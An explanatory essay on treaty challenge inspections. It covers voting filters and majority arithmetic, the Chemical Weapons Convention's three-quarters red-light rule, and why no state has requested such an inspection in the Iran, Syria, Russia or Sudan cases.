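# Who can demand a challenge inspection, on what evidence, and who can stop it

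## What a challenge inspection is and who can stop one

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit by inspectors to a place that one state suspects another of using to break a treaty. The place need not be on any official list. Treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear tests provide for such visits, and recent proposals for international limits on advanced AI borrow the idea.

A challenge inspection is one tool of verification, the work of checking that treaty members comply. In *Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, Caughley (2016) divides that work into monitoring what members do, analysing evidence that may point to a breach, and determining whether a breach has occurred. Caughley adopts the view that the main purpose of verification is to deter cheating.

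Most inspections, whether routine or short-notice, carry no accusation. In a routine inspection, inspectors come on a known schedule, usually to a site that the host government has declared. Some treaties add short-notice inspections, which leave the host less time to hide things. A challenge inspection does carry an accusation, and UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute, describes it as the most contentious type for that reason. Treaties still need challenge inspections because routine inspections depend on declarations. Asada (2006) points out in *The Challenge Inspection System of the Chemical Weapons Convention* that a system built on what states declare will do little about undeclared facilities, where a cheating state may well put its illegal work.

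### State A suspects state B

Suppose state A believes state B is hiding an undeclared plant that makes a banned weapon. A's analysts have satellite pictures of a fenced compound, some odd purchase records, and an account from an engineer who left B last year. Both states belong to a treaty that bans the weapon and provides for challenge inspections, so A can request one. A would then be the requesting state and B the inspected state.

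The treaty's organisation has three parts. All the members meet periodically in a conference. Between conferences, a smaller executive council elected by the members takes the decisions. A technical secretariat, the permanent staff under a director-general, employs the inspectors. The secretariat's job is to establish facts, and governments make the political judgement on whether B broke the treaty.

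What happens to A's suspicion depends on choices that the drafters of the treaty made long before.

A request from a member state usually triggers a challenge inspection, but a treaty's drafters could also give the secretariat the power to trigger one. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), a history of the nuclear test-ban talks, lists first among the questions about inspections that negotiators had to settle whether states, the organisation or either should be able to request one. Governments have intelligence services, but they also have trade deals and allies to protect. Secretariat staff have fewer such interests, but may know little beyond what they learn from states and shared sensors.

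The evidence threshold determines what information the request must contain and from which sources. With a very low threshold, A could simply name the compound and state its worry, while a high one would require A to build a case from approved sources. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, would require A to supply "all appropriate information" behind its concern, but it doesn't list permitted sources. The nuclear test-ban treaty, as published by its organisation, the CTBTO, is narrower. A request must rest on data from the International Monitoring System (a worldwide network of seismic, sound and radioactivity sensors), technical information from national technical means, or both. A's satellite pictures would fit that rule, but the engineer's story probably would not.

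National technical means are a state's own tools for watching other states, such as satellites, aircraft and seismic sensors. What else the term covers is disputed. UNIDIR notes that it is also a euphemism for everything a state's intelligence services can learn, and that negotiators have tended to avoid defining it. Only a few states own the best of these tools, so a treaty that admits findings from them gives those states an advantage. Excluding such findings, however, may leave A with nothing to submit, since there is no shared sensor network for detecting hidden factories.

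### Whether to warn B, and how fast to move

A may first have to ask B about the compound. There is a good case for this, since the compound might be a fertiliser works and a satisfactory answer costs far less than sending an inspection team. But asking also alerts B, which can then start cleaning the site before inspectors arrive.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention "should, whenever possible" try to clear up doubts among themselves first, but they may demand an inspection without doing so. Under the test ban treaty, the director-general must ask B for an explanation once a request arrives. B has up to 72 hours to give one, and the council receives it before voting.

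How much harm a delay does to an inspection depends on how quickly the evidence can fade or be removed. Asada cites arms control experts who hold that modern equipment could find traces of chemical weapons production in reaction vessels even after extensive scrubbing. A five-day delay may therefore do little harm, provided the inspectors reach the right vessels. Delay does more harm after a nuclear test, because aftershocks fade and some of the telltale gases are short-lived. Johnson reports that several delegations feared losing such evidence while a council deliberated. If B can take its banned equipment away on a lorry, even a one-day delay may be too long.

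### Red lights and green lights

Treaties with many members normally give some body the power to stop a request. They do it in one of two ways:

- Under a **green-light filter**, the inspection goes ahead only if a set majority of the executive council votes for it.
- Under a **red-light filter**, the inspection goes ahead unless a set majority votes to stop it.

A red-light rule is easier for the requesting state than a green-light rule, although it sounds stricter, because the inspection goes ahead if the council is silent or undecided. Johnson remarks that the terms confused some observers of the test-ban talks. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a red light, so an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it. The test ban has a green light, which means an inspection needs 30 of 51 council votes to proceed.

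The choice of filter also changes what the council argues about. Asada expects that under a red light members would discuss whether the request is frivolous or abusive, and the inspection would proceed unless someone made a persuasive case that it was. Under a green light, A has to persuade the council that the inspection should go ahead. The same thin file on the compound could be enough under a red light but have no chance under a green one, so the voting rule helps to set how much evidence A needs in practice, whatever the treaty's article on information provides.

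### Counting the votes

A majority can mean a majority of all the council's members or a majority of those who vote. The difference matters when many members abstain, as many probably will in a dispute between two states.

An invented council of 40 members decides by simple majority. Fourteen members abstain or stay away, which leaves 26 votes. A majority of all members is 21 votes regardless of turnout, while a majority of those voting is 14. The table gives the outcome when A leads 15 to 11 and when B leads by the same margin.

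| Rule | Votes needed | A leads 15 to 11 | B leads 15 to 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green light, all members | 21 in favour | Stopped | Stopped |
| Green light, those voting | 14 in favour | Goes ahead | Stopped |
| Red light, all members | 21 against | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Red light, those voting | 14 against | Goes ahead | Stopped |

When a simple majority of the votes cast decides, the two filters give the same result except in a tie. The choice of filter starts to matter when the majority is counted from all council members, or when the treaty requires a larger majority.

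When the rule counts all members, an abstention therefore helps one side, even if the abstaining government wants to offend neither A nor B. Under a red light it helps A, because, as Asada observes, members who are absent or abstain are in effect treated as favouring the inspection. Under a green light it helps B, because A still has to find its 21 votes. If the rule counts only votes cast, abstentions are left out of the total and the winning side needs fewer votes.

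Requiring a larger majority increases the effect. If it takes three quarters of the 40 members to stop an inspection, B must find 30 votes, and A's request survives if any 11 members support it, abstain or are absent. If it takes two thirds of all members to approve one, A must find 27 votes, and any 14 members can block the request by abstaining or being absent. One organisation can use both methods of counting. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, notes that the treaty's conference needs two thirds of the members present and voting to decide matters of substance, whereas the council's majorities are based on its full membership.

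A and B may themselves sit on the council. The chemical treaty bars both from the decision, and the test ban lets both join the discussion but not vote. Neither rule is quite even-handed when the required number of votes is fixed. Under a green light, only votes for the inspection count, so A loses a certain vote and B loses nothing. Under a red light, B is the one who loses a vote, because only votes against the inspection count.

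### If A is acting in bad faith

A request is frivolous or abusive if a state makes it without real grounds, or for another purpose such as spying or harassment. A might know that the compound builds aircraft engines and want to look at them, or it might want to embarrass B before an election. The council's vote is one defence against such requests, and treaties have others.

One check on abuse is punishment afterwards. The council of the Chemical Weapons Convention must review whether the requesting state abused its right and, if so, consider making it bear some of the cost. Under the test ban treaty, the CTBTO's council could also suspend that state's rights to request inspections and to sit on the council for a period. UNIDIR adds an informal penalty, since a state that makes a frivolous request leaves itself open to frivolous requests in return.

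Some treaties fix the number of inspections that a state must accept, or may demand, in a year. This quota limits harassment without anyone having to judge the requesting state's motives.

At the site itself, managed access lets B protect secrets unrelated to the treaty. Staff may cover equipment with shrouds, log off computers and remove sensitive papers, or let inspectors pick a sample of rooms instead of seeing them all. In return, the chemical treaty requires B to make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has covered is innocent. Good managed access makes the council's vote matter less, because a state that uses an inspection to spy learns less even if the council doesn't stop it. But it also gives a guilty B a way to hide evidence, and inspectors have to argue over each shroud.

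### Two errors, and a third failure

The council cannot see inside the compound, so it has only A's file and B's denial to go on. It can err by allowing a request that is baseless or meant for spying, in which case B loses money, suffers some embarrassment and perhaps reveals a few secrets. It can also err by stopping a justified request, in which case the banned plant keeps running and B has learned what A knows. With the same evidence, a rule that makes one error rarer will generally make the other more common, so reducing both requires better information.

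The main argument for a red light is that the second error looks worse where the weapon is dangerous and managed access works reasonably well. It is hard to judge how often states would abuse an easy rule. UNIDIR reported in 2003 that challenge inspections had been infrequent and that treaty members had not abused them. That is mildly reassuring, though states have few chances to abuse a right they seldom use.

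A third failure occurs when A never requests an inspection, and no voting record will show it. Asada gives several reasons why a state with real suspicions might not request one: B could retaliate with a request of its own, the file could expose A's intelligence sources, and an inspection that finds nothing could persuade the public that B is innocent.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose A is certain that the plant exists, puts the chance of getting past the council at 60 percent, and gives the inspectors an even chance of finding proof. A's request then succeeds 30 percent of the time. It fails in the council 40 percent of the time, and in the remaining 30 percent the inspectors find no proof and B announces that it has been cleared. A has shown its evidence in all three cases. If the filter is replaced with a red light that lets 95 percent of requests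 through, A's chance of success rises to 47.5 percent, but A may still decide to say nothing.

Penalties for abuse can further discourage states from requesting inspections. A state cannot be sure in advance that inspectors will find anything, and if they find nothing, an honest mistake can look much like a malicious request. The heavier the fine or suspension, the more certain an honest state must be before it requests an inspection.

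Johnson describes a comparison between the deterrent effect of challenge inspections and that of random drug tests for athletes. A state that may have to accept inspectors at short notice, at any time, has a reason not to cheat. The comparison holds only while governments actually request inspections. If B's leaders have watched other governments voice suspicions for years without ever filing a request, they have less reason to fear an inspection, even if the council would have allowed one.

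## The Chemical Weapons Convention: inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council object

Every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention may request an inspection of any place, declared or not, under another member's jurisdiction or control. The inspected state has no right to refuse. There is also no quota, according to Asada's chapter in Thakur and Haru (2006), *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, so a state may make any number of requests and may have to accept any number. Only the executive council can stop an inspection beforehand, and only if three quarters of its members vote to do so.

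### Twelve hours to object

The requesting state sends its request to the council and the director-general at the same time. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention's Verification Annex, requires the director-general to acknowledge receipt within an hour. The director-general checks only whether the request contains the required items, not whether the suspicion is credible, and helps the requesting state complete it if anything is missing. Once the request is complete, the secretariat starts preparing the inspection.

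Within 12 hours of receiving the request, the council can stop the inspection by a vote of three quarters of all its members if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the convention. The requesting and inspected states take no part in the decision. The council may keep discussing the case after the 12 hours, but this must not delay the inspectors.

In May 2002, 28 experts from eight countries met in Washington to try the procedure on an invented case. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) summarises their discussion. In the case, the United States suspects a fictional country of making chemical weapons at a state-owned industrial complex, and submits its request at 7:45 on a Monday morning in July. The council's chairman calls a meeting for 1 p.m. Members then have six hours and 45 minutes to hear the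 secretariat's briefings, get instructions from their capitals and vote.

The experts doubted that this would go smoothly. Many council members had their representatives in Brussels rather than The Hague, where the organisation is based, and it was unclear whether governments could send instructions fast enough. When it is 7:45 a.m. in The Hague in July, it is 12:45 a.m. in Lima. If the council fails to meet in time, the inspection goes ahead. The requesting state also chooses when the council's time limit begins, so it could pick an inconvenient hour.

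### Thirty-one votes out of 41

The council has 41 members, so the three-quarters majority needed to stop an inspection is 31 votes. If at least 11 members do not vote against it, the inspection proceeds.

Tucker points out that excluding the two states from the vote further helps the requesting state. If both sit on the council, stopping the inspection still takes 31 votes, so it goes ahead if nine of the other 39 members decline to vote against it. If only one of the two sits on the council, ten of the other 40 are enough. A government that wanted to stop an inspection might argue for counting three quarters of the 39 eligible members, which would lower the threshold by one vote, to 30, but the words "all its members" count against that reading.

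Under Article VIII of the *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1993), a member loses its vote when it owes at least two full years of contributions, unless the conference of all members makes an exception. Such a state could still hold one of the 41 council seats but, like an absent member, could not vote against an inspection.

Regional groups matter because the treaty distributes council seats partly by geography, and neighbours often coordinate. The workshop's case lists the real council members of mid-2002. The table sorts them by region and shows how many votes to stop an inspection would remain if every member of one group declined to cast one. It assumes that neither the requesting state nor the inspected state is on the council.

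| Regional group | Seats in 2002 | Votes left to stop the inspection | Margin over 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and North America | 10 | 31 | 0 |
| Africa | 9 | 32 | 1 |
| Asia | 9 | 32 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 8 | 33 | 2 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 36 | 5 |

No group could save a request on its own under that assumption, though the Western group came within one vote. That can change when both the requesting state and the inspected state are on the council, because neither can vote. If the United States had requested an inspection in Iran in 2002, when both had seats, and the other nine Western members had declined to vote against it, only 30 votes would have remained, one too few to stop the inspection. In the workshop's case the inspected state has no seat, so the United States would have needed those nine and one more member from any group to decline to vote against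 the inspection.

Stopping a request that the Western group supported would have been much harder. The African, Asian and Latin American members had 26 votes between them, including those of Japan and South Korea, which might well have taken the other side. Even with all 26, they would have needed all five East European votes and nobody absent. The experts concluded that a vote to block an inspection was extremely unlikely, though not impossible.

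Most of this protection comes from the red-light rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it, and less comes from the unusually large majority required. The council decides other matters of substance by two thirds of all its members, which is 28 votes. If that majority were enough to stop an inspection, a request would survive if 14 members declined to vote against it, instead of the current 11, which is a modest difference. But if an inspection needed 28 votes to be approved, any 14 members could block it by not attending.

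### From "any time, any place" to a filter

The United States proposed challenge inspections for the convention in 1984, when Vice-President George Bush took a draft treaty to Geneva. According to Smithson's *Still Rudderless*, a critical review of the convention's first two years, the draft provided for inspections at any time and in any place, with no right of refusal, and included a fact-finding panel. Smithson recalls that the proposal shocked other governments, because states then monitored arms control agreements only with national technical means. Even routine inspections between the United States and the Soviet Union did not begin until 1988.

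The United States made a weaker proposal in 1991. The 1992 compromise kept the right to request an inspection anywhere and added protection against frivolous or hostile requests. The Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum that negotiated the treaty, had the main terms in place by 10 August 1992. Its *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992) already contained the final wording of the three-quarters vote, the 12-hour limit and the rule on costs. The convention opened for signature five months later.

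The United States also sought safeguards for itself, so the dispute was not simply between a West that wanted inspections and other countries that wanted protection from them. Asada reports that the United States insisted on a clause that lets an inspected state take account of its constitutional limits on searches when it gives inspectors access. In 1989 the United Kingdom suggested an "ad hoc inspection" that a member could have requested without accusing anyone of a breach. Developing countries rejected it because it looked too much like a challenge inspection and because they didn't want more inspectors at their industrial sites.

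Statements governments made after the treaty came into force show more clearly why some states valued a filter and others worried about obstacles to inspection. India warned in 2000 against making challenge inspections routine before members had dealt with the potential for abuse, and compared an inspection to entering somebody else's house. The United Kingdom replied, in effect, that challenge inspections will not deter anyone if nobody expects them to happen, and it wanted states to use them regularly where they had significant concerns. The European Union argued in 2003 that deterrence depends on members being able to request and carry out an inspection at any time.

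The red-light procedure strongly favours the British and European side of this argument. States that fear abuse can vote against an inspection, but they will almost certainly lose unless the request has very little support. The rules on what happens after the vote give them more protection. The inspected state has up to 108 hours after the team arrives in the country before it must let inspectors inside the requested perimeter, and it can use managed access once they are inside. It may also propose a wider perimeter. The workshop's experts noted that this might keep inspectors away from sensitive buildings at first, but could also give a guilty state more places to hide things. Asada concludes that the decision to inspect is close to automatic, while the inspection itself is rather constrained.

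This division of labour seems sensible. A council with 12 hours and a short file can't easily tell an honest suspicion from a spying mission, whereas an escort at the site can see which room an inspector wants to enter and ask why. The drawback is that an inspection requested honestly faces the same delays and covered equipment as an abusive one.

### What "frivolous" and "abusive" mean

The convention does not define "frivolous" or "abusive". Its nearest guidance is in paragraphs 8 and 9 of Article IX, which allow requests only to resolve questions about possible non-compliance and require states to refrain from "unfounded" requests. The natural reading is that a frivolous request lacks real grounds and an abusive one has an ulterior purpose. A request to look for illegal missile exports would be clearly beyond the convention's scope.

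"Unfounded" is not one of the three grounds for stopping an inspection. A council majority could call an unfounded request frivolous, but it would have to show more than that the evidence was weak. The scope objection applies only if the request is "clearly" beyond the convention's scope, so members who are unsure should let the inspection go ahead.

It is unclear whether the organisation ever agreed criteria for abuse. The commission that prepared for the treaty's entry into force left a list of unresolved issues. Members urged the council in 2003 to settle them quickly, but Trapp reported in 2019 that the council had still not settled them all. Trapp's examples concern what states must declare, so they don't show whether criteria for abuse were on the list. Without agreed criteria, each council member has to apply its own idea of abuse, and members could easily disagree about at least three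 kinds of request.

The workshop's experts thought many countries would take it as an insult if a state requested a challenge inspection without trying to talk first, and China has described challenge inspection as a last resort. But the treaty doesn't require consultation, so skipping it is not in itself an abuse of the right to request an inspection.

Members might also disagree about a request made mainly to get the system working. Some of the experts in Washington wondered whether a state should request an inspection simply to test the mechanism and restore its credibility. Asada suggests that a state could request an inspection of a friendly country for this purpose. The request might look irregular, but Asada thinks it could still fall within the convention if it concerned a real question of compliance, however technical. A request that raised no such question would be much harder to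 defend.

Spying is the most obvious abuse, and probably the hardest to spot in advance. The requesting state may propose an observer to accompany the inspection, who doesn't share the inspectors' duty to protect confidential information. Tucker reports that in a British practice inspection, the person playing the observer had an intelligence mission and a list of things to find out. The hosts confined the observer to a small room. The observer then called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information.

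The council's vote would have been little use against this, since a request made for that purpose can look like an honest one. The inspected state can respond more directly by refusing the observer. But the treaty expects it to accept one normally, and the final report must record a refusal. A state with no violation to hide may decide that admitting a prying observer would do less damage than appearing to cover something up.

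### How little a request must show

A request must contain at least five things:

- the state to be inspected;
- the point where the inspectors will enter the country;
- the size and type of the site;
- the concern about possible non-compliance;
- the name of the requesting state's observer.

The requesting state has to identify the treaty articles at issue, describe the nature and circumstances of the possible breach, and supply "all appropriate information" behind its concern. Tucker writes that a concern is enough, that the treaty sets no standard of evidence, and that the requesting state need not reveal its sources. The request should contain enough detail to justify an investigation but can fall far short of conclusive proof. State A from the previous section could therefore rely on its engineer's account without naming the engineer.

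The workshop's model request shows how short a request can be. In the invented case, the United States has three kinds of intelligence: an American paediatrician has met a worker who said the plant was making "gas warfare agents", an intercepted telephone call concerns missing chemical ingredients for a defence ministry order, and infrared images show unusual activity at night. The request describes a commercial chemical complex of about 700 acres, alleges that the country is producing and storing chemical weapons there, and lists the articles this would breach, but it mentions none of the intelligence.

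Under Part X, the initial request must give the site's size and type, but the requesting state can supply the exact location later, as long as the director-general can pass it on at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive in the country. The council may therefore have to decide whether to stop an inspection without knowing where it will take place.

Requesting states have good reasons to share little evidence with the council and to delay naming the site. Council members generally pass what they hear to their governments, and the experts thought the council likely to leak, although it is supposed to be secure. The inspected state may be a council member and receive the request directly. Anything in the file could then help it find an informant or work out what a satellite can see. Naming the site early would also give the inspected state more time to move equipment.

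The inspectors need details, or they may spend their 84 hours searching the wrong buildings. Under the procedure the experts described, the observer can give them additional information in confidence. The convention allows a state to show the council very little and tell the inspectors much more.

The voting rule also makes private diplomacy unusually valuable. A requesting state needs only nine to 11 members, depending on who sits on the council, to refrain from voting to block the inspection. The experts suggested that it might consult key allies before filing. It could show those few governments intelligence that it would never share with all 41 members. Press reports and other public information would help persuade the rest, because they support the request without exposing a source.

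The threshold is so vague that no government can know in advance how much evidence other members will expect. The experts observed that this would make a decision to request an inspection political. Some favoured lowering the political and evidentiary threshold, but expected many members to oppose it. Members couldn't easily tighten the list of required information either. That would take a full amendment, because the drafters excluded Part X from the treaty's simplified procedure for technical changes.

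### Charging the abuser

If the council does not block a bad request, the remaining safeguard is a review after the inspection. The director-general sends the inspectors' final report to all member states. The council must then address any concerns about whether the inspected state violated the convention, whether the request was within the convention's scope, and whether the requesting state abused its right. Both states may participate in this review, although they could not participate in the earlier vote.

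If a state has abused its right to request an inspection, the council only has to examine whether that state should bear "any of the financial implications", and could decide that it should pay a small part of the cost or nothing. Unless the council charges that state, members share the cost of the organisation's work according to an adjusted version of the United Nations scale.

The treaty sets no special majority for this decision, so the council's ordinary two-thirds rule appears to apply. Charging the requesting state would then take 28 votes in favour, and 14 members could prevent it by abstaining or staying away. Abstentions would therefore help the requesting state both before the inspection, when the council can block its request, and afterwards, when the council can charge it.

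More serious penalties are possible but take longer. Under Article VIII, the council may ask a state to correct compliance problems, including abuse of rights, by a deadline. If the state fails to do so, Article XII allows the conference, on the council's recommendation, to restrict or suspend the state's rights, which could presumably include the right to request inspections. The convention forbids expelling any member.

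Asada cautiously suggests that the rule on costs might influence a state's decision to request an inspection. The money is unlikely to matter much to a large government. The workshop's case assumes a team of 30 inspectors, which would cost little compared with a major power's defence spending. It would be expensive for the organisation, which in 2002 had no separate budget for challenge inspections and would have had to cut routine ones. A poor country would have more reason to worry about the bill. This is a weakness in the penalty, because the states best able to spy through inspections are also the ones best able to pay for them.

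The council has had little chance to show how strict it would be. Mathews recalls in Thakur and Haru that in 1992 some people expected at least three or four requests for challenge inspections a year in the convention's early years. No state had made one when the book was published in 2006.

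## Why states have not used the chemical weapons challenge inspection

As of December 2026, no state had requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Trapp found no requests up to 2019. A request would be hard to keep secret, because the requesting state must send it to the executive council and the inspectors' final report goes to every member of the treaty.

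Since 2000, governments have accused Iran of keeping a large stockpile of chemical weapons, and Syria, Russia and Sudan of using them. Each time, at least one government could have requested a challenge inspection but took other action instead.

### Iran and Syria

In 2000 the United States publicly accused Iran of still making chemical weapons and of holding several thousand metric tons of agent. Greengarden points out in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the United States never followed this accusation with a request for an inspection. Such a stockpile would have been larger than the 1,308 metric tons Syria later declared. It would have needed tanks, bunkers and filling equipment, so inspectors would probably have found it if the United States had sent them to the right place.

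Syria joined the convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus. By June 2014 it had shipped out the chemicals it had declared, but inspectors had been able to verify only what Syria told them about, and chemical attacks continued. Researchers whom Greengarden cites counted at least 336 over the course of the civil war and attributed about 98 percent to the government.

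The council had prepared for this problem in its 2013 decision on Syria. It required the secretariat to inspect any site that a member identified as part of the Syrian weapons programme, unless the director-general thought the inspection was unwarranted or consultations resolved the matter. The council kept no power to stop such an inspection. Trapp reports that no member ever used this procedure either.

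At the Barzah research centre outside Damascus, states relied on inspections ordered by the council, and later on missile strikes, instead of a challenge inspection. In 2016 the council ordered inspections there twice a year. On 19 January 2017 the secretariat told Syria that a team would arrive in ten days. Syria postponed the visit for security reasons, and the inspectors got in on 25 February but did not see every area. After a further visit in November, they reported no listed chemicals in their samples and no prohibited activity. Five months later, after a chlorine attack on Douma, the United States, France and Britain bombed three sites, hitting Barzah with 76 missiles.

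Greengarden argues that the United States should have requested a challenge inspection of Barzah before bombing it. Inspectors could have tested soil, waste water and ventilation filters, with an American observer present. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival in the country, Syria would have had to start recording vehicles leaving the site. It would have had days to hide things, compared with the five weeks it had in 2017. Despite these advantages, the inspection might not have produced proof. Chlorine is used to make medicines, so a few cylinders at a research centre would have meant little unless inspectors could connect them to an attack.

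Later discoveries confirm that Syria had undeclared weapons. After President Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities cooperated with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty. An OPCW report (2026) describes a January 2026 visit to a military base that held undeclared items, some of them possibly chemical weapons. In May a team found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that inspectors had verified the destruction of 42 bombs by August.

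A challenge inspection might not have found these weapons while Assad ruled, because the teams of 2026 had a government that wanted them to succeed. Even so, in 2025 the OPCW had to postpone its visit to the base because nobody could guarantee the inspectors' safety.

### Russia: two poisonings and a war

In March 2018 somebody used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union, to poison the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed the Russian state. It could have requested a challenge inspection to look for the laboratory that made the agent or for an undeclared part of the old Soviet programme. But a poisoner needs very little Novichok, so the laboratory could have been small and almost anywhere in Russia.

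Britain opened a criminal investigation, expelled diplomats and asked the secretariat to confirm which agent the poisoner had used. It also demanded an explanation from Russia but, Trapp notes, did not follow the procedure in Article IX. British officials alluded to an undeclared Russian programme but never formally raised it with the organisation as a breach.

The opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia in August 2020, and doctors treated him in Berlin. Germany asked the secretariat for technical help, and the secretariat's tests pointed to a nerve agent of the Novichok type. In October 2021, 45 members put formal questions to Russia under Article IX. Russia replied with questions of its own. None of the 45 went on to request an inspection, which would have required them to choose a site, the same difficulty as in the Skripal case.

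In May 2024 the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, on the battlefield in Ukraine. It also concluded that they had used riot-control gas as a method of warfare, which the convention forbids. Russia denies this. Ukraine asked the secretariat for help, and laboratories found CS, a common tear gas, in samples from a trench near the front.

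Ukraine could bring experts onto land it controlled without a challenge inspection, but it would have needed one to get them into Russian depots. Munitions filled with chloropicrin there would have been strong evidence. Stocks of CS would have been much weaker evidence, because a state may keep it for policing.

### Sudan

Sudan comes closest to the case the drafters designed the challenge inspection for. The United States determined in April 2025 that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, during its war with the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. France 24 later reported that aircraft had dropped barrels of chlorine on a military base and on the al-Jaili oil refinery in September 2024. Sudan denies using chemical weapons.

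More evidence emerged in September 2026, when the *Washington Post* published an investigation based on documents from Middle Eastern security officials, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026). The documents pointed to 290 chemical munitions and to two sites linked with making and testing them. Experts whom the newspaper consulted found the material credible, but said that proof would require access to the sites, witnesses and physical evidence. A team of former OPCW officials interviewed eight witnesses in Nairobi and found their accounts consistent and credible, but with too many gaps to conclude that anyone had used chemical weapons.

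A challenge inspection could fill some of those gaps. At the two sites, inspectors could look for munitions, filling equipment and chlorine diverted from civilian use. At the refinery, they could ask for the clinic's records on the 20 or so workers who reportedly developed breathing problems.

Governments have pressed Sudan in other ways but have not requested a challenge inspection. allAfrica's *African Human Rights Commission Urges Further Probe* reports that in 2025 Chad, Benin and Mauritania, with support from Guinea-Bissau, sought clarification through the organisation. The council discussed the matter, and Sudan replied that it needed to see the information behind the American charge, according to the Sudan Tribune. The United States' *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)*, from March 2026, urged Sudan to declare any munitions and production sites and said the United States might reconsider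 its approach to Sudan's seat on the council.

In July the American ambassador went further and called on Sudan to give the secretariat "unhindered, transparent access". This was still an appeal for Sudan's consent, whereas a formal request would have removed its legal right to refuse. *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use* (Flatoff, 2026) reports that, around the time of that meeting, Sudan circulated an interim report by its own committee, which had found no evidence, and the United States imposed more sanctions. Sudan also claimed that it had invited American experts to investigate on the ground and that the United States had not replied.

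Sudan has told the UN Security Council that such allegations belong with the OPCW, according to the Sudan Tribune (2026). Any other member of the treaty could respond by requesting a challenge inspection, but the former OPCW officials and the director-general can't, because only a member state can request one.

### Who can start the alternatives

States have relied on several other procedures. They differ in who can start them and in whether the accused state must agree.

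| Procedure | Who can start it | Consent needed | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions under Article IX | Any member, directly or through the council | None to ask, but the accused state's for a visit | Navalny, Sudan |
| Technical assistance visit | The state that wants help on its own territory | Only that state's | Salisbury, Navalny, Ukraine |
| Fact-finding mission | The director-general | Syria's | Syria, from 2014 |
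| Attribution team | The conference of all members, by vote | None to investigate, but Syria's cooperation to work there | Syria, from 2018 |
| Special site inspection | Any member, subject to the director-general's judgement | None | None by 2019 |

Under Article IX, a member has ten days to answer another member's question. The two can also agree to arrange an inspection between themselves, which is roughly what Sudan says it offered the United States. If a member goes through the council instead, the director-general may set up a group of experts to examine the available information.

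A technical assistance visit works well for a state that has been attacked. Britain could show inspectors the evidence in Salisbury without Russia's permission, and laboratories could identify the poison. But such a visit doesn't give inspectors access to the suspected state's factories.

Under the convention, a member that has been attacked with chemical weapons can also request an investigation of alleged use. That was little help in Syria, where the government was the main suspect and would have had to request an investigation of itself. Another member could have started one there only through the challenge procedure.

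The director-general found a way around this in 2014. After informal talks with important member states, he agreed with Syria to set up a fact-finding mission, which the council then endorsed. The mission could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon but had no mandate to identify who had. A second team, also set up with Syria's agreement, looked for gaps in the country's declaration.

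Trapp argues that the mission's work depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support, because its arrangements were improvised and members had never negotiated its terms of reference or agreed a standard of proof. This also made it easier for both governments to attack the results.

In 2015 the Security Council created a separate body to identify the attackers, but Russia vetoed its renewal after the body blamed Syrian forces. Britain and its partners then took the question to a special session of the conference in June 2018. The conference voted 82 to 24 to instruct the secretariat to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria.

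The proposal passed only because the conference counts its majority from the votes cast, which meant it needed 71 of 106. Trapp gives the attendance as 152, so 46 states were present but did not vote for or against. If the conference had counted its majority from all 193 members, the proposal would have needed 129 votes and fallen 47 short.

In April 2020 the new attribution team blamed Assad's government for two sarin attacks in 2017. Al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) explains that this meant Syria had either hidden some of its sarin or made more. A year later the conference suspended Syria's voting rights. The members were thus able to establish a serious breach and punish it without requesting a challenge inspection.

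The alternatives that states have used either do not send inspectors into the accused state or send them only with its permission. States have not used challenge inspections or the special Syrian procedure, neither of which requires that permission.

### Testing the explanations

Tucker suspected that the United States did not request an inspection of Iran because it did not want to reveal its intelligence sources. That is plausible for a secret stockpile in 2000, but less convincing for Syria, where thousands of videos showed the attacks and their victims. Greengarden thinks this public material would have been enough for a request. It would certainly have supported the suspicion of a violation, although a video of an attack seldom shows where the government stored the weapon.

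The United States, however, had already revealed its suspicion of Barzah by bombing it. In Sudan, the newspaper reports of September 2026 gave every member something to cite without exposing its own sources. Governments have had only three months since then to prepare a case, so it is too early to read much into the lack of a request. But if no member has requested an inspection a year from now, the need to protect sources will be a weak justification.

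The fear that an inspection would find nothing fits more of the cases. In the Syrian case, the OPCW's critics were waiting for it to make a mistake. Greengarden quotes Laura Holgate, a former Obama administration official, who warned that a visit that found nothing would help Russia discredit the organisation. Trapp adds that a badly executed challenge inspection could have damaged the procedure.

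The risk of finding nothing depends on what inspectors are looking for. Investigators once found traces of sarin and mustard gas in an Iraqi Kurdish village more than four years after an attack. Chlorine disperses quickly, though it can leave telltale compounds in wood, concrete and cloth. In the Russian poisonings, the requesting state would have needed to find a tiny quantity of agent in an enormous country, so it presumably had little chance of success.

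Greengarden replies that a state can request another inspection, since there is no quota. That is legally correct, but a second request after a failed first one would be much harder to defend politically, and a third would begin to look like harassment.

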